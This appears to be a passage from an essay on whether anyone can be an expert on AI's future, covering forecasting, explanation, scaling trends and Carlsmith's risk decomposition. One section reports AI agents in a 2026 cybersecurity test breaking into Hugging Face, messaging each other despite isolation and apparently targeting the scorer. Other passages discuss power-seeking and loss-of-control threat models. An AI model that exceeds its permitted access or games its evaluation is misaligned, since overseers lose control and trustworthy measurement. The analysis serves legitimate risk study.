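In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann separates two things that people call anticipating the future. The first is preparing for events in the world as we know it. Firefighters do this when they train for an airplane crashing into a nuclear power plant, which may never happen but resembles accidents that have. The second is trying to anticipate a world that new technology has transformed. Nordmann thinks this is incoherent, because the people in that world will have changed along with their technology and will judge it by values that nobody has today.

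This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know whether people would be happy in a world where machines did every job. It is a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of whether machines will be able to do every job, or whether anybody will be alive in 2100, since neither forecast is about what those people would value. Values still affect these outcomes, because how strictly governments control AI in 2060 will depend partly on what voters then think of it.

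Nordmann adds that preparing well doesn't always require a forecast. He describes physics students who had to run across a court and drop a ball so that it would land on a marked spot. They knew the ball would keep moving forward, but many let go of it too late. A government could likewise practice shutting down a misbehaving AI system without knowing when it will need to, but it would still have to guess what kind of misbehavior to practice for. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes a similar reply to writers who think preparation doesn't need accurate prediction. He says learning from experience helps only if the lessons still apply later, and expecting them to apply is itself a prediction.

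### Limits that hold for any design

Some knowledge about unbuilt machines comes from laws that apply to all of them. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that no engine working between two temperatures could get more work out of heat than a perfectly reversible one, which could run backward as well as forward. A better engine could drive the reversible one backward, returning all the heat the better engine had used, and still have some work left over. Repeating this would produce work forever from nothing.

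Later physicists turned the limit into a formula. If *T*<sub>hot</sub> and *T*<sub>cold</sub> are the two temperatures measured from absolute zero, the largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work is 1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub>/*T*<sub>hot</sub>. For steam at 600 °C (873 kelvins) and cooling water at 30 °C (303 kelvins), that is 1 − 303/873, or about 65 percent. The limit applies to the steam turbine, which Charles Parsons invented 60 years after Carnot's book, and to engines that nobody has thought of yet. Carnot found it without knowing what a turbine would look like or when somebody would build one, and while wrongly believing that heat was a fluid that engines didn't use up.

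Computing also has limits of this kind. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop running. This limit applies to any AI system that runs on an ordinary computer, whatever its design or capability.

Bostrom recommends a method that the engineer Eric Drexler called *theoretical applied science*, which uses computer simulations and established physical laws to work out the properties of systems that nobody can build yet. Bostrom admits that it won't always settle whether an imagined technology is feasible. Part of the difficulty is that something can be physically possible without being technically possible, a distinction Nordmann draws. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics allow a system to do human mental work on that much power, but it doesn't follow that people can build one.

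Limits help most with questions about whether something is possible, and the four test questions mostly aren't about that. The price of electricity sets a minimum cost for running a machine, which helps slightly with question 2. But human extinction and human survival are both physically possible, so limits of this kind can't settle question 4.

### Successors and their predecessors

The engineer would probably rely on something simpler, the next model's resemblance to earlier ones. Many of the same people will build it, using similar data, chips and training methods. If her company's last four models were bad at admitting mistakes, she has good reason to test the fifth for the same fault. The test pilot likewise relies on a new aircraft's resemblance to earlier ones.

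Each new generation of AI resembles today's systems less, and the change can be sudden. Fisher and Severini credit Bostrom with the point that a detailed understanding of current AI isn't enough to say anything *with certainty* about artificial general intelligence, because artificial general intelligence is still hypothetical.

The history of AI supports Bostrom's point. For decades, many AI researchers wrote programs that followed explicit rules, often collected from human specialists. Avin describes deep learning, the method behind today's models, as a sharp break from that approach because it finds patterns in large amounts of data. Someone who knew everything about the rule-following programs of 1985 would have known very little about how a language model learns. Avin adds that the field has often wrongly predicted which tasks would be easy or hard for machines.

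But the words "with certainty" make Bostrom's point fairly modest. A doctor can't be certain how a new drug will affect a patient either, but she may still know much more about it than the patient does. Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree and thinks ruling out even one scenario counts as some success. He also doubts that the distant future is always harder to predict than the near future. For example, it may be harder to predict where a traveler will be in one hour than in five, when she will have reached her destination.

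The traveler example works because she has a destination and a timetable. People disagree about whether AI development has anything similar. Bostrom suggests it might. He proposes that if research doesn't stop, people will eventually gain every important capability that any possible technology could provide. He acknowledges this could be false, for example if physics permits a technology that is too difficult ever to develop. Even if the proposal is true, it gives no dates, and Bostrom says it leaves open whether people will use a capability once they have it.

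### Claims about a whole class of systems

An expert can also know something about every system of a certain kind without knowing which ones people will build. For example, if a company trains a model on raters' approval and the raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, both answers earn the same reward. This follows from how the training works, so it will also hold for a far more capable model in 2040 if developers still train models that way and the raters still can't tell the difference.

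The alignment researcher can be an expert on claims like this, which bear directly on question 3 but don't answer it. Training doesn't penalize convincing falsehoods, but that doesn't show that the model will tell them. She would need experiments to find out how often models do, and she would again face the problem of whether larger models resemble smaller ones.

Bareis and colleagues think that futures in which AI escapes control can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They advise looking more at the conditions such futures would require and less at the worst possible consequences. This advice fits class claims well. For instance, a committee could ask which systems have unsupervised internet access, and an official who knows the laboratories could answer without having a view about 2100.

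### How far each question is from existing systems

The sceptic's argument has most force where a question depends on systems very unlike today's. The table splits question 3 in two.

| Question | Systems it depends on | What existing systems reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A named benchmark by next year | Models in training now, and perhaps their successors | A great deal |
| 3. Unintended goals, in systems a laboratory can train now | Small models and current ones | The answer, if the tests are good enough |
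| 2. Every job done better and more cheaply | Machines, including robots, that outdo people at everything | Which tasks machines can do now and at what cost, but little about which will come last |
| 3. Unintended goals, in far more capable systems | Successors that might recognize a test | How the training method behaves on a smaller scale |
| 4. Extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 | Systems able to overpower people, perhaps several generations away | Whether some of the necessary abilities already exist |

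These distances change. For years, people who worried about question 3 had to imagine an AI system that broke into other people's computers without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation published by METR the following month found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, and that agents meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages. According to METR, the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked.

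This resembles the worry about a model that seeks approval by whatever means work. OpenAI wanted the agents to show their skills within the test, but METR's account suggests that many targeted the scoring instead. So for at least one group of systems, part of question 3 is no longer hypothetical. Investigators can study what the agents did and argue about why, as they would after a plane crash. The first premise of the sceptic's argument doesn't prevent them from becoming experts on this case, because they have had contact with the evidence.

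The agents were asked to use hacking skills in a test, so the case doesn't show that a model answering customers' emails would attack anyone. Investigators also have to infer what the agents were trying to do. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. That incident is weaker evidence of unintended goals because the tests were misconfigured, so the people who set them up were at least partly at fault.

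Bareis and colleagues collected their papers in September 2024, before any of this happened. A committee that read only those papers could reasonably have called unauthorized attacks by AI agents speculative, but it couldn't now. The answer to Question 4 has changed much less, because people discovered the break-in and responded to it, and nobody has seen a case in which they couldn't.

### When models change faster than people can study them

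Each new generation of models provides evidence on some questions that were previously speculative, but it also makes some existing knowledge out of date. The leading companies now replace their best models every few months. An investigator might spend the autumn learning exactly how one group of agents behaved. By the time she testifies about the future of AI, those agents may no longer be in use, and most customers could be using a successor that was trained on different data and behaves differently.

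Some of an expert's knowledge will last longer than the rest. The odd phrases that make a particular model ignore its instructions may stop working with the next release. Knowledge of the training method should last until developers change the method. Lessons about people and organizations may last for decades, since they were true of other technologies long before AI. One such lesson is that engineers can wrongly believe they have isolated a system.

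Nobody can be sure which findings will last. The best check is to repeat a test on each new model. If a fault appears in five successive models from three companies, it probably isn't a quirk of one of them, and a researcher has some reason to expect it in the sixth. But it may be that all five were trained with a method that isn't used for the sixth, so the five results can be much weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

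Repeating tests also requires access and time. The engineer can test a successor months before its release, while the alignment researcher, if she works outside the company, may have to wait until customers get it. If she needs six months for a careful study and the company releases a new model every four, her results will always describe a model the company has already replaced. She can still learn how models change from one generation to the next, which is closer to what the committee wants to know than how any single model behaves.

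## Predicting and explaining as two kinds of expertise

*Predictive expertise* is the ability to make accurate forecasts in a domain. *Explanatory expertise* is an understanding of why things happen there and what would change them. A person can have one without the other. For example, a researcher who has tested five generations of models may be able to say how the sixth will behave without knowing why, while another may understand exactly how one small model works but have no idea what the next large one will do. A committee usually wants both kinds of expertise, because it needs to know what is coming and what a law could do about it, and it may assume that anyone who has one has the other.

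### One structure or two

The best-known defense of that assumption is Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room inside. Then the mercury warms and expands much more than the glass did.

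This explanation combines particular conditions, such as the mercury in the glass tube and the hot water, with general laws about how glass and mercury respond to heat. If the explanation is sound, these statements are all true and together entail that the mercury will drop and then rise. Anyone who knew the conditions and the laws in advance could have used the same argument to predict it. For Hempel and Oppenheim, the only difference between explaining and predicting is whether the event has already happened.

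Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless it could have been used to predict the event. Many everyday explanations fail this test. Someone might say that a car overturned because a tire burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. By the same standard, someone who explains AI's recent progress but couldn't have forecast it has at best a partial explanation.

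Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the dispute that followed, points out that the thesis contains two claims: every full explanation could have been a prediction, and every scientific prediction, apart from statistical ones, is also an explanation. The philosopher Michael Scriven rejected both.

One of Scriven's counterexamples to the claim about explanations was paresis, a form of brain damage that only syphilis causes. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by his untreated syphilis, but she couldn't have predicted it, because most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. In another example, a man reaching for a dictionary knocks the table with his knee and spills ink on the carpet. Scriven said the man knows why the carpet is stained, and that a caveman could have known it just as well without knowing any physics.

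Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain the paresis, since something else must distinguish the few patients who get it. He thought the ink explanation assumes that such knocks generally have such effects. A caveman who relied on the rule that any opaque liquid stains any cloth would be wrong about mercury.

Hempel was right that there is more to learn in both cases. But the doctor's incomplete explanation is already useful. Although she couldn't have predicted the paresis, she knows that treating the syphilis would have prevented it.

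The claim that every prediction explains is harder to defend, because a correlation can be enough for a prediction. In one of Salmon's examples, a sudden fall in a barometer lets people predict a storm but doesn't explain it, since a change in the atmosphere causes both. Long before Newton, sailors could also use the moon to predict high water without any idea why the tides follow it. Hempel continued to defend the claim about explanations but came to treat the one about predictions as an open question.

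### Whether an expert has to understand

If the sailors could predict the tides better than anyone else, were they experts on tides? Croce holds that an expert must have understanding, and he notes that Oliver Scholz counts it as a symptom of expertise. Eder and Brössel report an argument for accounts like Croce's, that people can gain knowledge but not understanding by taking someone's word for it. This would explain why Max, who phones a mathematician for every answer, is not an expert even though his answers are right.

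Grundmann denies that understanding is either necessary or sufficient for expertise, and considers Ramanujan an expert who lacked it. Eder and Brössel also mention the general complaint that nobody has said precisely enough what understanding is.

A committee can avoid much of this dispute by choosing experts according to the question it wants to ask. Someone who reads trends well may be all it needs to predict how long a task next year's best model will complete. To predict how a two-year ban on large training runs would affect that figure, it needs someone who knows what has been driving the trend, because the past data contain no such ban.

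Explanatory experts can have track records too. Eder and Brössel point out that the predictions relevant to judging experts can be about any unknown fact, including one in the past, and that proofs, new methods and decisive experiments also count as achievements. Suppose the alignment researcher says she knows why a model flatters its users. She can predict how the flattery will change if she removes one kind of example from the training data, then test the prediction by removing it. If she gets ten such predictions right, the committee has good reason to think she understands the flattery, even if she has never forecast when anything will happen.

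### What specialists added to political forecasts

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) provides the main evidence that people who explain events for a living needn't be good at predicting them. From the mid-1980s to 2003, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, typically that something, such as a governing party's share of seats, would stay about the same, increase or decrease. The participants gave about 82,000 probabilities on roughly 27,000 forecasts.

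Tetlock asked each expert about regions they specialized in and regions they didn't. Specializing made hardly any difference to how well they predicted, so an expert on the Soviet Union did about as well on Soviet questions as an expert on Canada did. The undergraduates did clearly worse than both, so some knowledge helped, but Tetlock thought that anyone who followed the news attentively already had most of the benefit. Simple statistical models that extended past trends did better than any of the human groups.

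How participants explained events mattered more to their forecasting accuracy than how much they knew. Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling participants "hedgehogs" if they fitted events into one big theory and "foxes" if they combined many partial explanations and expected exceptions. The hedgehogs forecast worse than the foxes. They did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialty, perhaps because they knew enough to build a convincing story around almost any outcome.

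The economist Bryan Caplan argued that Tetlock left out questions he considered too easy. Specialists might have done far better than the public on those, so the results may show only that specialists aren't much help on hard questions that divide them. Critics have also objected that the people answering outside their specialty were well-informed professionals. Comparing them with specialists shows how little the last few years of study added, but is weak evidence about the value of knowledge in general.

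A third problem, which matters more here, is that Tetlock scored forecasts, not explanations, so nobody knows whether the specialists' explanations were any good. If most of them were wrong, the study isn't evidence that good explainers predict badly. The results also come from politics, where mechanisms are poorly known and people react to one another, whereas an astronomer who understands orbits can predict eclipses extremely well. The study supports the modest conclusion that people can know a subject thoroughly and explain it fluently without being able to forecast it. Tetlock's later tournaments, in which short training improved scores a little, also suggest that forecasting is partly a separate skill.

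### Trends without explanations

AI has good examples of prediction with very little explanation. The best known are *scaling laws*, equations that predict how well a model will do from its size and the amount of data its developers train it on. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this equation to the results:

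loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of pieces of text in its training data. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data were. For a model with 70 billion adjustable values and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the equation gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

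The engineer can use an equation like this to estimate the loss of an expensive model before her company pays for it. But researchers got the exponents by fitting a curve, and there is no generally accepted theory of why they have these values. The equation also doesn't show what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do that one with a loss of 1.94 can't, so someone could predict the loss perfectly and still be surprised when the model learned to write working software.

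METR's task lengths are closer to what a committee wants to know, but they explain just as little. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, could complete 320-minute tasks half the time. The length of tasks that models could complete at that success rate had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

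If task length starts at 320 minutes and doubles every 196 days, it doubles 3.7 times in two years, growing by a factor of 13. A model in late 2027 would then complete tasks of about 70 hours, a little under two working weeks. If task length doubles every 89 days instead, it doubles 8.2 times, growing by a factor of nearly 300. The tasks would then be about 1,570 hours long, or nine months of full-time work. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 22, though both use METR's data.

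The faster trend looks better so far, based on one early check. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March. For that month, the faster trend implies about 14 hours and the slower one about 8. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which makes further checks difficult.

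The data alone can't show which trend will continue, because that depends on why task lengths have been growing. The faster trend may last if the recent speedup came from a new training method that any company can keep extending, but it probably won't if the speedup came from a one-time increase in spending.

Forecasts that extend trends have a mixed record. Russell and Norvig's chess forecast came true, but one by the historian Henry Adams did not. Fisher and Severini describe how Adams applied the pattern of growth in coal extraction to human thought and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

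Some trends last partly because people work to keep them going. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip followed a regular curve. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, its success led the Semiconductor Industry Association to adopt it in a formal technology roadmap. Chip companies could then use the curve as a planning target. A forecaster who knew only the curve couldn't have said what would happen if the companies stopped trying to meet it.

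### Explanations without dates

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what calculations a trained model performs internally. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. During training, the network memorized its examples and did badly on new ones, then rather suddenly started getting them right.

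Nanda and colleagues found that the network represented each number as an angle and combined the angles using trigonometry. To check this, they removed the parts that seemed to carry out this method, and the network's performance collapsed. They also saw the method form gradually, well before the network's scores on new examples jumped. This is among the best explanations anyone has of how a neural network does something.

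It explains only how one tiny network does one sum. Understanding it completely would not help anyone predict when a model will be able to run a warehouse. Researchers have since found parts of the mechanisms in much larger models, but knowing how a model does a task today does not show when models will be able to do tasks that none can do yet.

### When a mechanism gives a forecast

Someone who knows how a thing works can forecast what it will do only if their knowledge of the mechanism leaves out nothing important, they know the starting conditions, and nothing outside the mechanism interferes before the event.

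Astronomers can meet all of these for an asteroid. In February 2025, NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3 percent, and within days it had cut the figure to almost nothing. Astronomers were using the same laws of gravity, but they had measured the orbit more precisely and so knew the starting conditions better. Outside interference is now possible, though, because in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. A future impact forecast may therefore have to include a guess about what governments will do.

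Astronomers can't calculate the orbits of asteroids that nobody has found, so they take the relationship between energy and frequency in small impacts and extend it to larger ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers also estimate how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe. Combining the two gives the probability of such an impact.

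The relationship between the energy and frequency of asteroid impacts is roughly a power law, the same kind of curve as a scaling law. AI forecasters therefore have curves to extend, but they lack a threshold, because nobody knows what loss or task length a system would need to do every job, let alone to overpower people. Some forecasters have proposed a threshold by assuming that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption far more tenuous than the ones about asteroids, and they add that it doesn't address loss of control.

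| Event | Mechanism complete enough | Starting conditions known | Nothing outside interferes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of a tracked asteroid | Yes | Yes, after enough observations | Yes, unless people deflect it |
| 3. Unintended goals, in a model a laboratory can train now | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Every job done better and more cheaply | No | Partly | No |
| 4. Extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 | No | No | No |

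The conditions nearly hold for question 3 because the alignment researcher controls most of what matters. She chooses the data, the reward and the random numbers the model starts from, and she can keep everyone else away from the experiment. But if two goals would earn the same reward in training, she can't reliably predict from theory which one the model will end up with. She can partly make up for this by training the model 20 times, changing one thing at a time, but that won't work for a system too large to train repeatedly or too capable to test safely.

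On question 2, the growth economist understands part of the mechanism, such as how falling chip prices affect the cost of running a machine. She doesn't have a theory of which abilities the last few jobs require or how much research it will take to build them. Much of what she would need to know about current systems is secret. A war that stopped chip production could also delay the date by years, and her model wouldn't predict the war.

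Question 4 has the same problems. Its outcome, unlike an asteroid's orbit, may also depend on whether governments believe the forecast. An expert could still forecast without a mechanism, as Karnofsky's election modelers do, but she wouldn't get the regular feedback they get.

### Whether the dispute is about history

Fisher and Severini trace the dispute over whether AI will transform society mostly to beliefs about history. They call the two camps transformationalists and skeptics, each with a strong and a weak form. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a strong transformationalist, considers the transformation inevitable, while Bostrom, a weak one, considers it likely. Theodore Modis, a weak skeptic, also makes long-range forecasts but expects growth to level off. The philosopher Margaret Boden, a strong skeptic, doubts that such forecasts are worth making.

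According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a side has to answer three questions, whether they notice or not:

1. Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could people tell?
2. How far ahead does it make sense to predict technology?
3. Will innovation speed up, stay steady or stagnate?

They say that none of the answers can be proved scientifically. If so, the engineer's technical knowledge doesn't help her much with question 2, on when machines will do every job. Their case is weakest on intelligence, because a machine could do every job better and more cheaply whether or not it was really intelligent. Some skeptics would answer that certain jobs require real comprehension, such as seeing which facts matter in a new situation, but that is a prediction that machines will fail at those jobs, and people can test it.

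Researchers can measure how much worse forecasts get the further ahead they look, so how far ahead to predict is also partly an empirical question. But they have few scored forecasts that span several decades, so questions about 2060 still leave plenty of room for judgment.

Kurzweil and Modis disagree about the pace of innovation, and their dispute shows that the thesis is partly right but incomplete. Both think individual technologies follow S-curves, growing quickly and then leveling off. Kurzweil thinks each new technology takes over from the last, so overall progress stays exponential, while Modis thinks overall progress levels off too.

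Past data can't easily show whether growth will stay exponential or level off. In the standard S-curve, growth that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10 percent below the exponential curve it started on, a gap that errors in the data could hide. To tell the curves apart early, a forecaster needs to know where the ceiling is, and fitting a curve to past data is a poor way to find it. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72 percent. Fisher and Severini note that use in the United States has since passed 90 percent.

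Technical knowledge can help predict the future of AI. Engineers know something about how much electricity and useful text remain for training. They disagree about whether models that learn mainly from other models' output will get worse, but they can run experiments to find out. Fisher and Severini concede that such questions are technical. This weakens their argument more than they seem to realize, because the answers help determine whether AI progress will speed up or stagnate.

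Their own evidence for stagnation provides another example. They cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort would have to grow by about 5.5 percent a year to keep progress at the same pace. If AI systems doubled the effective amount of research in one year, they would make up for 13 years of decline. Whether they can do this depends on how well they design experiments and how much computing those experiments take. The engineer and the economist can both study that without a theory of history.

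Fisher and Severini are more persuasive about dates several decades away and about question 4, where technical evidence runs out. They suspect that even expert surveys reflect hidden views of history. In 2014 Bostrom used such surveys to argue that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century, but about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organizers ran. Many of them may already have believed in accelerating progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a follow-up to the 2022 extinction tournament, which traced many of the disagreements about AI risk to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

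Fisher and Severini want these debates to include many more philosophers of history, science and technology, as well as political theorists. They could point out when an engineer is relying on a theory of progress without noticing it. But their expertise is mostly in explaining. A historian may explain very well why factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, but Tetlock's results give no reason to expect her to predict when the next such change will happen any better than an attentive newspaper reader.

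## Questions that span many fields

The chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control, the subject of question 4, depends on many smaller questions from different fields. An engineer, an economist and a historian could each give the committee a sound answer to one of these, and question 4 would still be open. Somebody has to get answers from people who rarely work together and combine them.

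### Taking question 4 apart

Predicting when transformative AI will arrive is only one part of question 4, but even that part involves several smaller questions. In 2021, Karnofsky listed the questions behind his foundation's technical reports and the fields he thought each one required.

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Are AI capabilities getting more impressive over time? | AI, history of AI |
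| How do AI models compare with animal and human brains? | AI, neuroscience |
| How do AI capabilities compare with those of animals? | AI, ethology (the study of animal behavior) |
| What would it cost to train a large system for a difficult task? | AI, curve-fitting |
| What do the years, researchers and money spent so far suggest on their own? | Philosophy, probability |
| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history |
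| What has hype about AI been like in the past? | History |

The growth economist is qualified on one of the seven rows. The engineer can help with four, though for two of those she also needs someone who studies brains or animals. None of the rows covers what a very capable system would do, or whether people could stop it.

Carlsmith (2021), who worked at the same foundation, also covered those parts in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He set out six steps that would together cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The last column below is this report's addition and matches the steps to fields. Most of them fit some field fairly clearly.

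| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Expertise it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% | Machine learning, plus all of Karnofsky's fields |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Economics, military strategy |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Alignment research |
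| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Safety engineering, the study of companies and regulators |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Security, crisis management, international relations |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Ethics |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 percent. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that didn't fit all six steps, and he left out other dangers, such as people using AI to take power for themselves. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. His deadline is 30 years earlier than the one in question 4, so his figure isn't an answer to that question, but answering it would require knowledge of much the same fields.

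The alignment researcher is the committee's best witness on only one of the steps in the table. If she convinced Carlsmith that that step's probability should be 80 percent instead of 40, his total would double, but the committee would have learned nothing about whether governments would react in time.

### How small disagreements multiply

Suppose the committee asks a different specialist about each of the six steps. If they all say 60 percent, the product is 0.6<sup>6</sup>, or about 5 percent. If they all say 80 percent, it is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26 percent. Two colleagues who gave 60 and 80 percent for a single step might not think they disagreed much, but over six steps the same difference changes the product by a factor of (0.8/0.6)<sup>6</sup>, or about 5.6.

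The gap gets that wide only when the specialists all err in the same direction. If three say 60 percent and three say 80, the product is 11 percent. A bias the specialists share is therefore a bigger risk to the committee than individual mistakes, which partly cancel out. Six specialists chosen from one circle of friends are likely to share a bias. Carlsmith admitted to this problem, since the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

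When he put in low and high figures for every step, his answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

The same arithmetic helps explain how the two alignment researchers arrived at 70 percent and 1 percent. If the risk consisted of six equally likely steps, the first researcher would be giving each step a 94 percent chance and the second would be giving each step 46 percent. That is still a real disagreement, but it is easier to imagine two sensible people having it.

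### Answers that depend on other fields

Multiplying the specialists' estimates gives the right answer only if each specialist assumes that the earlier steps have happened. This is awkward because those steps are outside the specialist's own field.

Suppose the committee asks the official whether governments would contain an AI system that was seizing power. She will probably think of the governments she knows. But governments would face this situation only if companies had already released dangerous systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage, and governments that allowed this would probably be worse than average at dealing with AI.

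Suppose, for example, that governments are equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful governments have a 20 percent chance of allowing a disaster and, if one happens, a 10 percent chance of failing to contain it. For careless governments, the chances are 80 and 70 percent. The overall chance of a disaster is then 50 percent. An official who estimates the chance of failing to contain it without considering the earlier step will average 10 and 70 percent to get 40 percent, and so put the chance of an uncontained disaster at 20 percent. The correct answer is 29 percent, because once a disaster has happened, the government is four times as likely to be careless as careful, which raises the chance that it fails to contain the disaster to 58 percent.

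Dependence can also make the answer lower. Carlsmith thinks serious failures would probably lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to use less nuclear power. If a trillion-dollar disaster would frighten careless governments into taking more care, the official should lower her figure again. She may not be able to tell from her experience of ordinary regulation which effect would be stronger.

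### Whether an expert on the whole must know every part

All this suggests another argument that nobody is an expert on question 4:

1. Question 4 has parts that belong to different fields.
2. To be an expert on a question with parts, a person must be an expert on every part.
3. Nobody is an expert on every part of question 4.
4. Therefore nobody is an expert on question 4.

The third premise is hard to deny. But if the second were true, there would also be no experts on whether a nuclear power plant is safe.

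In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen published a study of that question for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study needed people who knew about pumps, operator mistakes, how wind carries radioactive material and how radiation harms the body. The team drew possible accidents as branching trees. A tree might start with a burst pipe and then divide according to whether each safety system worked. The team estimated a probability for each branch, combined them, and put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

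Reactor analysts also have to account for dependence between failures. If a plant has two pumps that each fail one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if one in 20 of each pump's failures comes from something that disables both, such as a flood, both will fail about one time in 1,700. In the year of Rasmussen's study, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged the cables of several safety systems.

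A review panel concluded in 1978 that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. Since then, five reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima have suffered severe core damage, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the team's figure, although the team studied only American designs. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of five can still be useful, and the operating record allowed people to find out roughly how wrong this one was.

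Climate assessment brings together even more fields. For the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, specialists estimated how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. They used the physics of clouds and oceans, temperature records since industrialization, and evidence about ancient climates. These sources are partly separate, so each is a check on the others. The specialists settled on about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

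So the second premise is false. A team can answer a question with many parts even if no member is an expert on all of them. But the reactor and climate teams had advantages that people who estimate AI risk lack.

Reactor analysts can agree on the parts by looking at the plant, but people who study AI risk divide it up in different ways. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument as Carlsmith but treats having the wrong goals and seeking power as separate claims. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four components and calls putting numbers on them "a daunting task." According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method, so each estimate reflects one person's assessment of the factors. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews techniques that companies could borrow from other safety-critical industries. Those techniques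 work best with failure records, but most of Carlsmith's steps have none.

Climate scientists also had an easier question in that they didn't have to predict how much carbon dioxide people would emit. They estimated that warming by the end of the century would range from about 1.4 °C to 4.4 °C across several levels of emissions, without saying how likely each level was. On question 4, experts also have to predict what companies and governments will decide to do. An AI panel could copy the climate scientists by estimating the risk with and without a particular law. This would suit a committee considering the law, but the panel would still need figures for how often training produces systems that seek power.

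### Combining answers as a skill

A defender of the argument could require only that someone be good at combining the parts, rather than an expert on every one. Combining them may well be a separate skill. A person who has it will notice when the engineer and the economist mean different things by "automated," when two specialists have counted the same evidence twice, or when the official has judged her step without assuming that the disaster before it has already happened. Interactional expertise in several fields would help her notice these things, but she would also need to be careful with probabilities, and people can talk fluently with specialists without having that skill.

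People can test how well someone combines knowledge from several fields by using questions that resolve quickly. Whether a new rocket launches this month depends on its engines, its software, the weather and a license. Suppose a specialist on each gives a project manager the probability that it won't delay the launch, and she then gives her own probability that the rocket will launch. If her forecasts are regularly more accurate than the product of the specialists' probabilities, she is adding something that none of them supplied.

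Someone who combines estimates from many fields can't make up for a part that nobody understands. If the right figure for the alignment step could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, her final answer could vary by a factor of nine however well she handled everything else. Carlsmith's report is careful work of this kind, and he explains every figure except the first, which he took from a forecast he didn't defend there. But his care isn't evidence that his total is accurate.

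### Whether a group can be an expert

If no single person can combine the parts well enough, perhaps a group can. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole experiment from their own knowledge. He thought that either the group knew the result although no member did, or a person can know something without having the evidence for it.

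A group like this can be an expert on a truth-linked account if its answers are reliably true. It can also meet Quast's conditions if clients can hold it responsible for its work, as a regulator can with a team of safety analysts. Skill accounts also allow for group expertise, since a team can practice together and get feedback on its joint answers.

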